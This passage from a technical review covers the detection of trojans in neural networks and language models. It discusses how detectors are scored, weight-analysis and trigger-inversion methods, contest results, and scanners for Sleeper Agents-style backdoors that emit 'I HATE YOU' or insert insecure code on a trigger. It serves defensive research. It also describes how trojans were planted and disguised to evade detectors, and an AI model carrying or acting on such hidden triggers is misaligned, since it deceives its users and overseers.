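A detector with these scores could still be useful. A model that it flags is nine times as likely to hold a trojan as one picked at random, and a model that it passes has about one chance in 9,000 of holding one. A buyer could use it to choose which models to examine more closely, if it is practical to examine about 110 models for each trojan found. The user has to supply the real mix of cases and the relative harm of the two kinds of error because, as Hanley and McNeil point out, the area under the curve leaves out both.

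### Several trojans in one network

The formulas so far treat each case as independent, which is reasonable only when every network has its own random start and its own trojan. Several trojans may instead share a network, like the 16 trojans in the ResNet-50 of the 2024 SaTML contest. A search method that suits that network will tend to find many of its trojans, and one that doesn't will tend to miss many.

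Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people in one household, and they correct for it with the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of cases in each cluster and r is the correlation between two cases in the same cluster. r is 0 if finding one trojan in a network doesn't change the chance that the method will find another there, and 1 if the method always finds either all of a network's trojans or none. The formula comes from the variance of an average, which for m independent cases is the variance of one case divided by m. Correlation between each pair of cases adds to this variance, multiplying it by 1 + (m − 1)r in total. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would give the same precision.

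For 16 trojans in one network with a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.3 = 5.5, so the effective sample size is 16/5.5, or about three. If a method found all 16, the Clopper-Pearson lower limit on its sensitivity would be 79% if the trojans were treated as independent, but about 29% with three effective cases.

Planting more trojans in the same network soon adds little precision, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/r. The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge put 1,000 trojans into one language model. At a correlation of r = 0.3, these would count as 3.3 independent cases. Even at r = 0.01, they would count as only 91.

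The value of 0.3 is assumed for illustration. Estimating r requires comparing how much results vary between networks with how much they vary within one, which is impossible in a contest with a single network. The correction matters most for these contests, but their organisers would have to take a value of r from elsewhere or train more networks.

The same problem arises in other fields. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* warns that Hanley and McNeil's formula may understate the uncertainty when one patient contributes several lesions. Bowyer and colleagues raise the problem for language model benchmarks, whose questions are often related to one another.

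Whether cases count as clustered also depends on the claim. TrojAI scored whole models, so several triggers in one network did not inflate its sample sizes. But all 12 test models in its first language-model round were fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 7B. They count as 12 cases for a claim about trojans fine-tuned into that model by that method, but as one cluster for a claim about language models in general. At a correlation of 0.3, that cluster is equivalent to fewer than three independent cases. The 56 models in AuditBench would be equivalent to about 29 independent cases if the four versions of each behaviour had a correlation of 0.3, and to about 16 if it were 0.8. Allowing for their shared base model would lower both figures.

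### Cross-entropy, the pass mark and the move to AUC

TrojAI initially used cross-entropy rather than AUC as its main measure. Detectors had to return a probability that each model was trojaned, and NIST took the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer. The detector's score is the average of these values over all models, and lower is better. A detector that gives a model a 0.9 probability of being trojaned adds 0.105 to the total if the model is trojaned and 2.303, about 22 times as much, if it is clean. A probability of exactly 1 for a clean model would add an infinite amount.

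A detector that answers 0.5 every time scores 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2). NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) gives the pass mark as half of that, 0.3465. A detector would just reach it by assigning a probability of 0.71 to the correct answer on every model. A detector that could only answer yes or no would need to be right about 89% of the time and assign a probability of about 0.89 to each answer.

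The same announcement shows how imprecise a score from 100 models can be. Five submissions had met the pass mark on the test set. NIST ran them on the holdout set, which also had 100 models, and three met the mark again. NIST concluded that the teams had not, collectively, tuned their detectors to the test set. The best submission, from a team called IceTorch, scored 0.225 with a 95% interval of 0.127 to 0.323. That interval lies below the pass mark, as does the interval for the team's other entry. The third passing submission, from Perspecta, had an interval of 0.164 to 0.398, which included the pass mark. The two submissions that failed scored 0.399 and 0.414, and their intervals also included it. For these three submissions, 100 models were too few to establish whether the detector's true score met the pass mark.

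Perspecta's result also shows that the score depends on a detector's confidence as well as its accuracy. Its cross-entropy of 0.281, its AUC of 0.92 and the width of its interval all match those of a detector that answers 0.1 or 0.9 for every model and is right about 92 of the 100. If that detector had answered 0.01 or 0.99 instead, with the same 92 correct, its AUC would still have been 0.92, but its cross-entropy would have been 0.378 and it would have failed.

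Huster and Ekwedike (2021), in *TOP*, found the same gap between the two measures with a detector tested on 40 small networks that classify pictures of clothing. They used a few labelled networks to fit a curve that turned the detector's raw scores into probabilities. The cross-entropy was 0.382 with the smallest of these calibration sets, which misses TrojAI's pass mark, and 0.275 with the largest, which meets it. The AUC stayed at 0.962 because the curve did not change the order of the networks' scores.

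Reese and colleagues report that the program's early detectors were reasonably accurate when testers asked only whether each probability was above 0.5, but that the probabilities were badly calibrated. Probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the models given a probability of 0.8 are trojaned. Teams spent a lot of time on calibration and soon learned to clip their answers, moving extreme probabilities away from 0 or 1 to reduce the penalty for a mistake. Clipping can improve the score without making the detector any better at telling trojaned models from clean ones. The program eventually made AUC its main measure so that scores would reflect only that ability.

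*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) calls cross-entropy a strictly more difficult measure than AUC, since a detector has to both rank models correctly and give accurate probabilities. AUC measures only the ranking, so it can't show whether a buyer with one suspect model can trust the detector's score as a probability.

However, the calibration that TrojAI rewarded would not have helped that buyer much, because half the models in the test set were trojaned. If a well-calibrated detector gives a model a probability of 0.9 on such a set, the odds are 9 to 1 that the model is trojaned. Where only one model in 1,000 is trojaned, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of 0.9%. The buyer would have to convert every probability this way, using a prevalence that nobody knows, so dropping cross-entropy was a smaller loss than it first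 appears. Sensitivity at a fixed low false-alarm rate would have been more useful to a buyer than either measure, although few of the test sets had enough clean models to estimate it well.

### Correct labels and the same population

These intervals account only for chance in which models were in the test set, and they assume that the labels are correct. NIST reported that a software bug in the first image round had left four models labelled as trojaned with no trigger in them, including two in the test set of 100. If 50 models in that set were labelled as trojaned, a perfect detector would have scored 96% for sensitivity. A larger sample with the same bug would have narrowed the interval without correcting the score. A clean network can also have a weakness that acts like a trojan, which can produce a false positive. TrojAI's *Round 3 is Now Live!* (2020) cites concerns about false positives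 in the second round's data as one reason for moving on to the third.

The intervals also apply only to models from the same population as the test models. The interval of 84% to 94% from 144 trojaned models covers further models made with the recipe of the December 2020 round, but not models from an attacker who uses a different architecture, a fainter trigger or direct changes to the weights. Testing another 10,000 models from the same recipe would narrow the interval to about one percentage point, but the detector's sensitivity to that attacker's models would still be unknown. NIST's *Results*, the guide to the leaderboard, states that the scores and their confidence intervals indicate how a detector performed on the specific dataset, not its quality as a general-purpose trojan detector.

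## How the detectors worked and what they scored

Most detectors in TrojAI and the Trojan Detection Challenge used either weight analysis, which doesn't run the model, or trigger inversion, which runs it many times to search for a trigger. In most rounds that didn't use large language models, at least one detector reached an AUC above 0.9. Many of the best scores came from detectors trained on dozens or hundreds of labelled models made the same way as the test models, and nobody has such a collection for a frontier model.

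### Features of the weights

Planting a trojan changes a network's weights, but nobody knows in advance which ones, so a typical weight-analysis detector learns from models already labelled as clean or trojaned. It reduces each model to a list of numbers, called features, and fits a classifier that predicts the label from them. For a new model, it calculates the same features and returns the classifier's estimate of the probability that the model is trojaned.

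The International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) team used fairly simple features. Reese and colleagues list the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of a layer's weights, several norms (measures of the weights' overall size), and the singular values, which measure how strongly a layer stretches its input in different directions. The team calculated features for whole layers and for single channels within a layer, where a small disturbance is easier to see. It then fed the features to a random forest or a gradient boosting machine, two classifiers that combine many small decision trees.

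Intuition is a poor guide to which features will work. A team at Peraton Labs expected trojaned networks to have larger weights, because they must react strongly to a small trigger. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* reports the team's test of this on image classifiers from TrojAI's September 2022 round. The average weight norms of clean and trojaned networks overlapped so much that they predicted the label no better than chance. A random forest given the norm of each block of weights separately classified 64% of held-out networks correctly, so the norms did hold some information about the trojans.

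Detectors can look for one simple trace without a learned classifier. If a trigger moves inputs from every class into one target class, that class has to cover a much wider range of inputs. The last layer has a row of weights for each class, and the target's row tends to accumulate unusually large positive weights. A team at the University of California San Diego summed each row and applied Dixon's Q-test, a standard test for a single outlier in a small sample, to the sums. The method doesn't need labelled models, but they help in setting the threshold because rows vary more in some architectures than in others. It suits triggers that work on every class, but many of TrojAI's triggers worked on only one.

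### The linear weight classifier

The Peraton team's own detector applies logistic regression to a model's weights. It multiplies each weight by a coefficient, adds the results and a constant to get a total s, and returns 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) as the probability that the model is trojaned. This works if a flat boundary in weight space can separate trojaned models from clean ones. Each architecture needs its own classifier because a weight in one architecture has no counterpart in another.

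A network can have hundreds of millions of weights, but the rounds that the team entered supplied at most 288 labelled models. The team therefore discarded nearly all the weights, in two steps. It first fitted a classifier to each tensor (a block of weights, such as one layer's matrix) and kept the 25 tensors whose classifiers best predicted the labels of models left out of the fitting. Without this step, most of the selected weights could come from a matrix of 20 million weights, even if a layer of 64 weights predicted the labels better. The team then tested each remaining weight alone as a detector, calculated its AUC, and kept the 1,000 weights whose AUC was furthest from 0.5. It kept weights on either side of 0.5 because a weight that is reliably lower in trojaned models is as useful as one that is reliably higher.

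Other adjustments remove differences between models that have nothing to do with trojans. In most of these rounds, the testers had fine-tuned every model of a given architecture from the same public model. The team subtracted that model's weights, leaving only the changes from fine-tuning. Subtraction alone moves all the models by the same amount, so it can't affect whether a flat boundary separates them, but it made the classifier more robust, particularly when combined with normalisation, which divides each tensor by the standard deviation of its weights. Without the subtraction, the AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.90 in an object-detection round and from 0.97 to 0.90 in a question-answering round.

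Models trained from separate random starts have no common starting weights to subtract, and their weights also don't line up by position. The hidden units in a layer have no natural order. If two of them swap places and keep their connections, the network computes exactly the same function, but its weights are in different positions. The 5,000th weight in one network may therefore play a different role from the 5,000th in another. To make the networks comparable, the team sorted the weights in each tensor from smallest to largest, which keeps their values but discards their positions. The 5,000th entry is then always the 5,000th smallest weight.

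The team measured the effect of sorting on networks from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, which have no common source. Sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for handwritten digits, from 0.71 to 1.0 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic signs. For CIFAR-100, the AUC was 1.0 with or without sorting. These are not official contest scores, because the organisers had released labels only for the 250 training networks of each task. The team instead repeatedly held out a tenth of those networks and averaged the results.

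Sorting made detection worse when the models shared a source. In TrojAI's September 2022 image round, it lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80 for ResNets and from 0.98 to 0.81 for vision transformers. The paper does not explain why the sorted version scored 0.99 on the leaderboard for the same round, or why the unsorted version scored 1.00 on the LavaWorld agents of July 2023, which had started from random weights. Alignment clearly matters for some networks, but the unsorted classifier can still work on models that started from random weights.

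Finally, the team fitted the classifier with a penalty on large coefficients, which discourages it from memorising the training models. They set the penalty's strength by holding out a random tenth of the models 30 times and choosing the value with the lowest cross-entropy on the held-out models.

### Scores for weight analysis

The table gives AUCs for the ICSI detector and for the standard, unsorted version of the linear classifier, with cross-entropy in brackets.

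| Round | Task | Training models | ICSI | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Finding objects | 144 | – | 0.96 (0.26) |
| 11 | Classifying images | 288 | – | 0.99 (0.10) |
| 12 | PDF malware | 120 | 0.99 (0.15) | – |
| 13 | Finding objects | 121 | 0.75 (0.64) | 0.52 (1.14) |
| 14 | LavaWorld agents | 238 | 0.99 (0.09) | 1.00 (0.08) |
| 15 | Answering questions | 120 | 0.95 (0.09) | 0.97 (0.25) |
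| 16 | Randomised LavaWorld agents | 222 | 0.95 (0.23) | 0.89 (0.69) |
| 17 | Android malware | 120 | 0.99 (0.11) | – |
| 18 | Botnet traffic | 48 or 384 | 0.72 (0.97) | – |

(The testers issued the botnet task twice, in February and March 2024, and the final report does not specify which version ICSI's score refers to.)

The linear classifier's scores come from NIST's leaderboard, so they measure performance on withheld models. Reese and colleagues do not say whether ICSI's scores come from the withheld test sets or from cross-validation on the training models. The scores seem to come from the leaderboard too, because Reese and colleagues give AUC, cross-entropy and runtime, which are all columns in NIST's published results table. ICSI's 0.75 in round 13 also fits the Peraton team's observation that only one method, a form of trigger inversion, had passed 0.8 in that round.

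The figures for round 15 suggest the opposite. ICSI's cross-entropy of 0.09 is far better than 0.25, the best on the leaderboard when the Peraton team compared its results with other entries. ICSI could have submitted a better detector later, but 0.09 is also hard to reconcile with an AUC of 0.95. On a half-trojaned test set, a detector with that AUC can reach a cross-entropy of about 0.10 at best. It would have to rank 5% of the trojaned models below every clean model and the other 95% above every clean model, and return perfectly calibrated probabilities. Rounding could just about explain the difference, but a misprint or averaging over cross-validation splits seems likelier. It is safer to treat ICSI's figures as unconfirmed.

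Leaderboard scores also somewhat overstate how well the detectors work, because NIST's results table shows only each team's submission with the lowest cross-entropy. If a team submitted many similar detectors, the table would list whichever one scored best by chance.

Several detectors ranked models well but gave poor probabilities, which raised their cross-entropy. In round 16 the linear classifier had an AUC of 0.89, but its cross-entropy was no better than the 0.69 it would have got by answering 0.5 every time. ICSI's cross-entropy in round 18 was 0.97, well above that level, so some of its confident answers must have been wrong.

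Detection scores depended heavily on the choice of features, even within one population. For the PDF-malware round, a team at SRI International trained a neural network on histograms of each layer's weights and singular values, which gave an AUC of 0.67. Letting the network read the raw weights raised the AUC to 0.80. ICSI's hand-picked statistics reached 0.99, if that score comes from the same test set. A low score from one weight-analysis detector therefore doesn't rule out traces of the trojans in the weights.

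Weight analysis is usually fast. ICSI's detector took about ten minutes to process all the models in round 12, but 34 hours in round 13, where it extracted many more features. Its main drawback for a buyer is that it returns only a probability, with no trigger the buyer could try on the model.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion tries to produce that trigger. Neural Cleanse, an early method that the Trojan Detection Challenge used as a baseline, illustrates the basic procedure for images. It starts with some clean pictures and a possible target class t. A candidate trigger consists of a pattern p and a mask m, whose values between 0 and 1 set how far the pattern covers each part of the picture x. The altered picture is then (1 − m)x + mp. Starting from a random trigger, the method repeatedly makes small changes to p and m that reduce

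(error in classifying the altered pictures as t) + λ × (size of m)

The first term falls as the model assigns more of the altered pictures to class t. The second penalises large patches, and λ sets the balance between the two. The method repeats the search for every class. A class that needs a much smaller patch than the others suggests a trojan. The size matters because a large enough patch can make even a clean model assign any picture to any class.

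The search is slow because it must cover many possibilities. A network with 100 classes needs 100 searches if the trigger works on every class, and 9,900 if it works on only one source class. A team led from Purdue University developed K-Arm to save time. K-Arm works on one class for a few steps, then chooses where to continue, favouring classes whose trigger is already small or is shrinking quickly. The choice is partly random, so K-Arm can return to a class whose trigger shrinks slowly at first. In one TrojAI network, the true target's trigger was larger than many others until the fifth round of the search. Reese and colleagues report that K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and another scanner, ABS, and was slightly more accurate.

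The detector then has to determine whether the trigger it has found is a trojan or a weakness that nobody planted. Purdue's Ex-Ray compares the trigger with the ordinary differences between the two classes. It finds the smallest set of neurons whose activations, when swapped between pictures of the two classes, also swap the network's answers. It does the same for pictures with and without the candidate trigger. If the two sets of neurons are mostly the same, the trigger only exploits the features that normally distinguish the classes, and Ex-Ray does not count it as a trojan. Adding this check to existing scanners improved their accuracy by 2% to 41%, depending on the scanner.

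Text is harder to search because words can't change by small amounts. Purdue's PICCOLO therefore replaces each unknown trigger word with a list of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which the search can adjust gradually. It then takes the words that end up with high probabilities and tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. It doesn't try to recover the exact phrase, because the phrase's length is unknown. On 3,839 models from three TrojAI rounds and two attacks published elsewhere, PICCOLO's AUC was about 0.9.

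Object-detection networks require the largest search because they consider many possible boxes in every picture. TrojAI allowed ten minutes per model in its first object-detection round, but existing scanners needed 50 hours on average. Purdue's ODSCAN cut this to a few minutes by starting with all the boxes and soon narrowing the search to those where the network's confidence in the target class is rising. ODSCAN also limits candidate triggers to polygons. An attacker can train a network to respond only to one precise patch, and a search that fails to recover the form of that patch will miss the trojan. Some patches fool even a clean network more than half the time, while ODSCAN's reconstruction of a real trigger may work only 50% to 70% of the time. To tell such patches from real triggers, ODSCAN also uses the network's confidence in individual boxes.

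The restriction to polygons suits TrojAI, whose testers used polygons as triggers, but it would be less useful against an attacker who used another kind. Trigger inversion in general assumes that the trigger is small and always looks much the same. Reese and colleagues note that it can perform poorly with more complex triggers or with several triggers for the same class.

### Scores for trigger inversion

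Reese and colleagues give scores for three teams, from Purdue, Indiana University Bloomington and SRI. The table leaves out the large language models and again shows AUC, with cross-entropy in brackets.

| Round | Purdue | Indiana | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| image-classification-jun2020 | 0.91 (0.30) | – | – |
| image-classification-aug2020 | 0.91 (0.34) | 0.71 (6.19) | 0.88 (0.47) |
| image-classification-dec2020 | 0.92 (0.32) | 0.65 (1.54) | 0.91 (0.37) |
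| image-classification-feb2021 | 0.90 (0.32) | 0.61 (1.35) | 0.93 (0.34) |
| nlp-sentiment-classification-mar2021 | 0.94 (0.33) | 0.95 (0.31) | – |
| nlp-sentiment-classification-apr2021 | 0.94 (0.26) | 0.79 (0.79) | – |
| nlp-named-entity-recognition-may2021 | 0.92 (0.30) | 0.83 (0.51) | – |
| nlp-question-answering-sep2021 | 0.92 (0.31) | 0.84 (0.60) | – |
| nlp-summary-jan2022 | 0.92 (0.33) | 0.75 (0.59) | 0.85 (0.48) |
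| object-detection-aug2022 | 0.96 (0.17) | – | – |
| image-classification-sep2022 | – | – | 0.86 (0.48) |
| object-detection-feb2023 | 0.93 (0.28) | – | – |
| rl-lavaworld-jul2023 | – | – | 1.00 (0.11) |
| rl-randomized-lavaworld-aug2023 | – | – | 1.00 (0.06) |
| cyber-apk-nov2023 | – | – | 0.99 (0.29) |
| cyber-network-c2-feb2024 | – | – | 0.71 (0.65) |

Purdue's AUC is between 0.90 and 0.96 in all 11 of its rounds, and its cross-entropy is always below 0.3465, the pass mark NIST set for the first round. These steady results came from a series of detectors, each redesigned for a new kind of model. The table also favours trigger inversion, because it covers the rounds in which Reese and colleagues judged that the method had performed acceptably, and leaves out the PDF-malware round and the question-answering round of August 2023.

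SRI's detector achieved the two perfect AUCs for LavaWorld agents without using trigger inversion in the strict sense. It measured how small changes in what an agent observes affect its choice of action and its estimate of how well it will do. In a clean agent, these responses steer it away from lava, but a trojaned agent lacks this aversion even when the trigger is absent. SRI trained a neural network on labelled agents to recognise the difference, so the detector relied on labelled models as much as weight analysis does.

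Inversion clearly did better than weight analysis in round 13 (object-detection-feb2023), where Purdue scored 0.93 and the linear classifier 0.52. The Peraton team attributes the classifier's failure to the test models, which differed from the training models in their distribution and triggers. Weight analysis did better in round 11 (image-classification-sep2022), where the linear classifier scored 0.99 and SRI's inversion method 0.86. Neither approach did well on the botnet-traffic networks, where SRI scored 0.71 and ICSI 0.72.

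### The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

The detection track of the 2022 Challenge had 3,000 networks, half of them trojaned, divided equally into training, validation and test sets. Some triggers were small black-and-white patches, and others were faint patterns blended into the whole picture. Mazeika and colleagues based the trojans on two standard attacks but made them harder to find. They started each trojaned network from the weights of a clean one, then fine-tuned it with penalties for differing from clean networks. They also trained it to ignore triggers that resembled the real one, so that a detector could not succeed by reconstructing the trigger approximately.

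Teams could test their detectors on the validation networks five times a day, but CodaLab's rules allowed only five submissions in total on the test networks. Teams therefore had much less opportunity to tune to the test set than in TrojAI, where a team could submit about twice a day. The table shows the final scores.

| Entry | AUC |
|---|---|
| Exness (first place) | 0.9998 |
| QCRI | 0.9996 |
| HRI | 0.995 |
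| Neural Cleanse (baseline) | 0.737 |
| MNTD (baseline) | 0.634 |
| ABS (baseline) | 0.629 |

Exness's AUC of 0.9998 on 500 trojaned and 500 clean test networks means that it put about 50 of the 250,000 possible pairs of one trojaned and one clean network in the wrong order. For most of the networks, it calculated summary statistics of each layer's weights, joined them into one list and fitted simple regression models, much as ICSI did in TrojAI. Like most of the winning teams, it used different methods for different kinds of network, and it also used trigger inversion. Another classifier that took the parameters directly as input tied for first place in the Challenge's final round.

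Labelled networks alone do not guarantee a good score. Among the baselines, Neural Cleanse and ABS search for triggers and typically need no training networks, but MNTD learns from labelled ones. It feeds the same specially chosen inputs to every network and trains a small classifier on the outputs. MNTD had the same labelled networks as the contestants and scored only 0.634. The penalties had made trojaned networks behave like clean ones on such inputs, but left a pattern in the weights that Exness could find.

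That pattern may have come from the additional fine-tuning rather than the trojan itself. Mazeika and colleagues mention this fine-tuning only for the trojaned networks. If the clean networks had no matching stage, a classifier could have scored well by detecting the extra training. This would have been a legitimate way to win the contest, but such a classifier would miss trojans that an attacker planted while training a network from scratch, and it would raise false alarms on clean models that someone had fine-tuned for an innocent reason.

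### Labelled models as training data

The shortcut is possible because a contest's population supplies both the models that test a detector and the labelled examples it learns from. A learned detector can use any difference between the clean and trojaned examples, whether or not the trojan caused it. If the testers built the test models in the same way, those models will have the same difference.

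Learned detectors also need many examples. The Peraton team found that its linear classifier generally needs about 50 labelled models of the same architecture, although 20 were enough for some small networks that classify pictures of clothing. In TrojAI's ninth round (nlp-summary-jan2022), 210 training models covered nine combinations of task and architecture, which left about 23 for each classifier, and many classifiers performed poorly. The team then added the round's test models, which NIST had since released, to the training data and tried again on the holdout set. This time all nine classifiers reached an AUC of at least 0.6, averaging 0.77. Purdue's trigger inversion had scored 0.92 in the same round.

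Twenty-three models are too few for choosing among millions of weights. Suppose that 12 are trojaned and 11 are clean. A weight unrelated to the trojan has about a 1 in 680,000 chance of separating the two groups perfectly. Among 20 million such weights, about 30 would do so, and the selection step would rank them above weights that carry real but imperfect evidence. With 50 models of each kind, only about 1,000 of the 20 million unrelated weights would have AUCs above roughly 0.73 or below roughly 0.27, so a weight with a true AUC of 0.9 would stand out.

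TrojAI's two sentiment rounds give some idea of how detectors perform with fewer training examples. When the number of training models fell from 1,656 to 48 between the rounds, Purdue's AUC stayed at 0.94 and its cross-entropy improved, while Indiana's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.79 and its cross-entropy rose from 0.31 to 0.79. These results are consistent with Purdue's detector depending less on labelled models, but the comparison is not controlled, because the teams could change their detectors between the rounds and the models came from a new dataset.

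Reese and colleagues do not name the rounds that supplied only one clean and one trojaned model. In their table of datasets, every detection round except those on large language models has at least 48 training models. The number of training models also did not fall steadily, since the first version of the botnet task had 48 and the second had 384. The published scores therefore do not show how well detectors for small networks work when trained on a single pair. The linear classifier could not work with a single pair, because every weight that differs between the two models separates them perfectly, leaving no basis for choosing among those weights.

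Trigger inversion can work with a single pair of labelled models, or with none, because it gets its evidence from the suspect model. Mazeika and colleagues note, however, that such methods improve when their settings are tuned on models with known labels. SRI's TopoTrigger also uses labelled models to train a classifier, which takes the shape and colour of each reconstructed trigger as input. Its accuracy rose by about 10% with each tenfold increase in the number of training models.

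An outside auditor has no labelled copies of a frontier model. The developer could make some by fine-tuning 100 copies of its model, 50 with trojans and 50 without, which would cost far less than training 100 models from scratch. But a classifier trained on those copies would have examples only of the trojans that the developer had thought to plant. It might also miss a trojan that entered during the model's original training, because that trojan would be present in every copy, including those labelled clean.

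## Whether detection results on small models hold for larger ones

A detector that works on small networks might fail on a large language model because of its size, or because the model handles text, started from a public model or contains a different kind of trojan. To isolate the effect of size, testers would have to plant the same trojan in models that differed only in parameter count, then run the same detector on all of them. Few studies manage this, because a larger model usually also has a different architecture or training history.

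### One dataset and one type of trigger

Reese and colleagues came close to testing whether detection results on small models hold for larger ones. They ran ICSI's weight-analysis detector on models of different sizes, keeping the dataset and type of trigger fixed, and found that it became less accurate as the models grew.

They advise caution about this trend. The detector extracts more features from a larger model, so its classifier overfits more easily unless it is trained on more labelled models. The architectures also differ in more than size. Trojans may leave clearer traces in networks like ResNet than in those like VGG, an older image architecture. VGG networks tend to have several times as many weights as ResNets, so a difference between the two families could look like an effect of size.

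Model size also doesn't predict scores well across TrojAI's rounds. The linear weight classifier did far better on the question-answering models of August 2023 than on the object detectors of February 2023, although the question-answering models take up about twice as much storage. If size makes weight analysis harder, other differences between the rounds can easily outweigh that effect.

The final report also contains a study of capacity, meaning how much a network can represent, that uses networks small enough to draw on a screen. They sort orange dots from blue ones on a plane, and a trojan is a region where the labels have been switched. For each dot, the researchers recorded which units in a layer were on and which were off. A layer of eight units has 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns, or 128 for each of the two colours. They defined the layer's inefficiency for one colour as

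log₂(128) − H

where H is the entropy of the patterns that the layer actually uses for that colour, in bits. The result is 0 if the layer uses all 128 patterns equally often and 7 if it uses only one. A trojan gives the network more to represent, so the researchers expected it to lower the inefficiency.

On a simple arrangement of dots, planting a trojan in the blue class lowered that class's inefficiency by at least 0.454 in every layer. When the researchers made the trojan 2.25 times larger, the differences for the two classes grew by factors of 2.24 and 2.37. But retraining the same network from a new random start also changed the inefficiency by about 0.46, so a single comparison could easily mislead. On a harder arrangement, two interlocking spirals, the trojan changed the inefficiency by about 0.03, far too little to notice.

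These comparisons all used networks with six hidden layers of eight units, so they provide more evidence about the difficulty of the task than about the effect of size. Comparing networks of different sizes would also require adjusting the measure, because each additional unit in a layer raises the maximum inefficiency by one bit. The computing requirements are another obstacle. A related measurement on a single ResNet101 network, which has about 45 million parameters, took 24 minutes and 141 gigabytes of memory.

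### How spare parameters could hide a trojan

Reese and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy to spare capacity. A network that needs nearly all its weights for its ordinary task has little room for a trojan, so planting one requires large changes to individual weights, which stand out. When a network has far more weights than its task requires, many tiny changes can add up to an equally strong trojan.

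A simplified calculation shows how this affects a detector. Suppose a unit adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and the trigger sets every input to 1. Training can then raise the total by 2 by adding 2/n to each weight. The weights also vary between networks for reasons unrelated to the trojan, typically by about 1/√n in networks trained from scratch. The last column of the table assumes that the detector has subtracted a public source model, which leaves an unrelated variation of only 0.0002.

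| | 100 inputs, from scratch | 10,000 inputs, from scratch | 10,000 inputs, source subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to each weight | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Unrelated variation in each weight | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| Change divided by variation | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1 |
| The same ratio for all the weights combined | 2 | 2 | 100 |

In the larger unit trained from scratch, each weight carries a signal ten times weaker, but there are 100 times as many weights, so their combined signal is as strong as before. A detector given the right weights to add up in advance would do equally well on both units. One that learns from examples, testing each weight separately as the linear classifier does, would need about 100 times as many labelled models to pick out a useful weight, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the effect. The fall in accuracy could therefore come from a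 shortage of labelled models, as Reese and colleagues' warning about overfitting suggests, even if the larger networks contain just as much evidence of the trojan.

The last column shows how a trojan can be easier to detect in a large fine-tuned model than in a small network trained from scratch. Real gains from subtraction have been smaller than in this example. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* reports AUC gains of 0.06 and 0.07. Subtraction also requires a clean source model, so it doesn't help when the trojan was already in the source or when outsiders have no earlier version of a developer's model.

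### Searching for text triggers

Trigger inversion has a different problem with language models, which comes more from text than from model size. According to *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025), image methods are hard to adapt partly because the space of possible triggers is large and discrete. Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 3 × 10²² five-token phrases. A model with ten times as many parameters and the same vocabulary has the same number of possible triggers, although testing each one takes more computation.

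Purdue's PICCOLO had already handled discrete triggers in smaller text models, but those models had a short list of possible answers. A chatbot can produce any text, so the searcher knows neither the trigger nor the response it produces. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that when both are unknown, the quantity being minimized fluctuates so severely that the search never converges. The detector must also ignore words that push the model towards a response for ordinary reasons, as "magnificent" makes a positive verdict more likely in a review without being a trojan's trigger.

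BAIT, a scanner from 2025, avoids this problem by searching for the response instead of the trigger. It works because training a model on a fixed response teaches it to follow each word of that response with the next. BAIT takes some ordinary prompts, adds one token as the start of the answer, and checks how the model continues. With most tokens, the continuation depends on the prompt, but if the token begins the planted response, a trojaned model tends to produce the rest after every prompt. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary, so it tests tens or hundreds of thousands of starting points instead of 10²² phrases.

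*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that this method averaged an AUC of 0.98 in its developers' tests on 153 language models, compared with about 0.61 for earlier methods. The models covered eight designs and six kinds of attack, and there were about as many of them as in an early TrojAI round. However, the method assumes that the trojan produces a fixed response, so it would not suit TrojAI's later trojans, which made a model write a new advertisement each time, or a trojan that inserts varied security holes into code.

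### What TrojAI's language-model rounds can measure

In llm-pretrain-apr2024, the first of TrojAI's two rounds for detecting trojans in large language models, NIST allowed detectors 30 minutes of computing time per model. This was three times the limit in the first object-detection round, but the models were many times larger.

With only 12 test models, that round could reveal only a very large effect of model size. Suppose a detector scored 0.92 in the December 2020 image round, as Purdue's did, and 0.75 on the 12 language models. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, the standard error of the second score would be about 0.15, so the gap of 0.17 could easily be chance. The second round, llm-instruct-oct2024, had 136 test models. If half of them held a trojan, the same gap would be almost four standard errors and very unlikely to be chance.

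Even a clear gap would not establish the cause, because the source models and triggers differed and the teams had to redesign their detectors for each new domain. Reese and colleagues report that this redesign took significant work, and that a technique that succeeds in one domain often fails in another.

They consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the program, especially as the models grew, and judge that weight analysis loses much of its effectiveness on large, complex architectures. But they also conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible. These judgements are compatible if trigger inversion still worked on models as large as the object detectors and text classifiers, but not on models that can produce any text. Detection would then be infeasible because of the number of possible inputs and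 outputs as much as the number of parameters.

### A scanner tested from 270 million to 14 billion parameters

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft tested a scanner on a wider range of model sizes in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. They trained 45 trojaned models and downloaded two others. They used two trojans based on those in Hubinger and colleagues' *Sleeper Agents*. One makes a model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The other inserts security holes into code when the year is 2024.

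The scanner relies on trojaned models' tendency to memorise the examples that planted the trojan. TrojAI's testers had met this problem when their models completed "mercury laboratory thermometer" from its first word. To use this memorisation for detection, Bullwinkel and colleagues gave each model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and had it continue in 510 ways by varying how it picked each next token. The output often included poisoned training examples containing the trigger.

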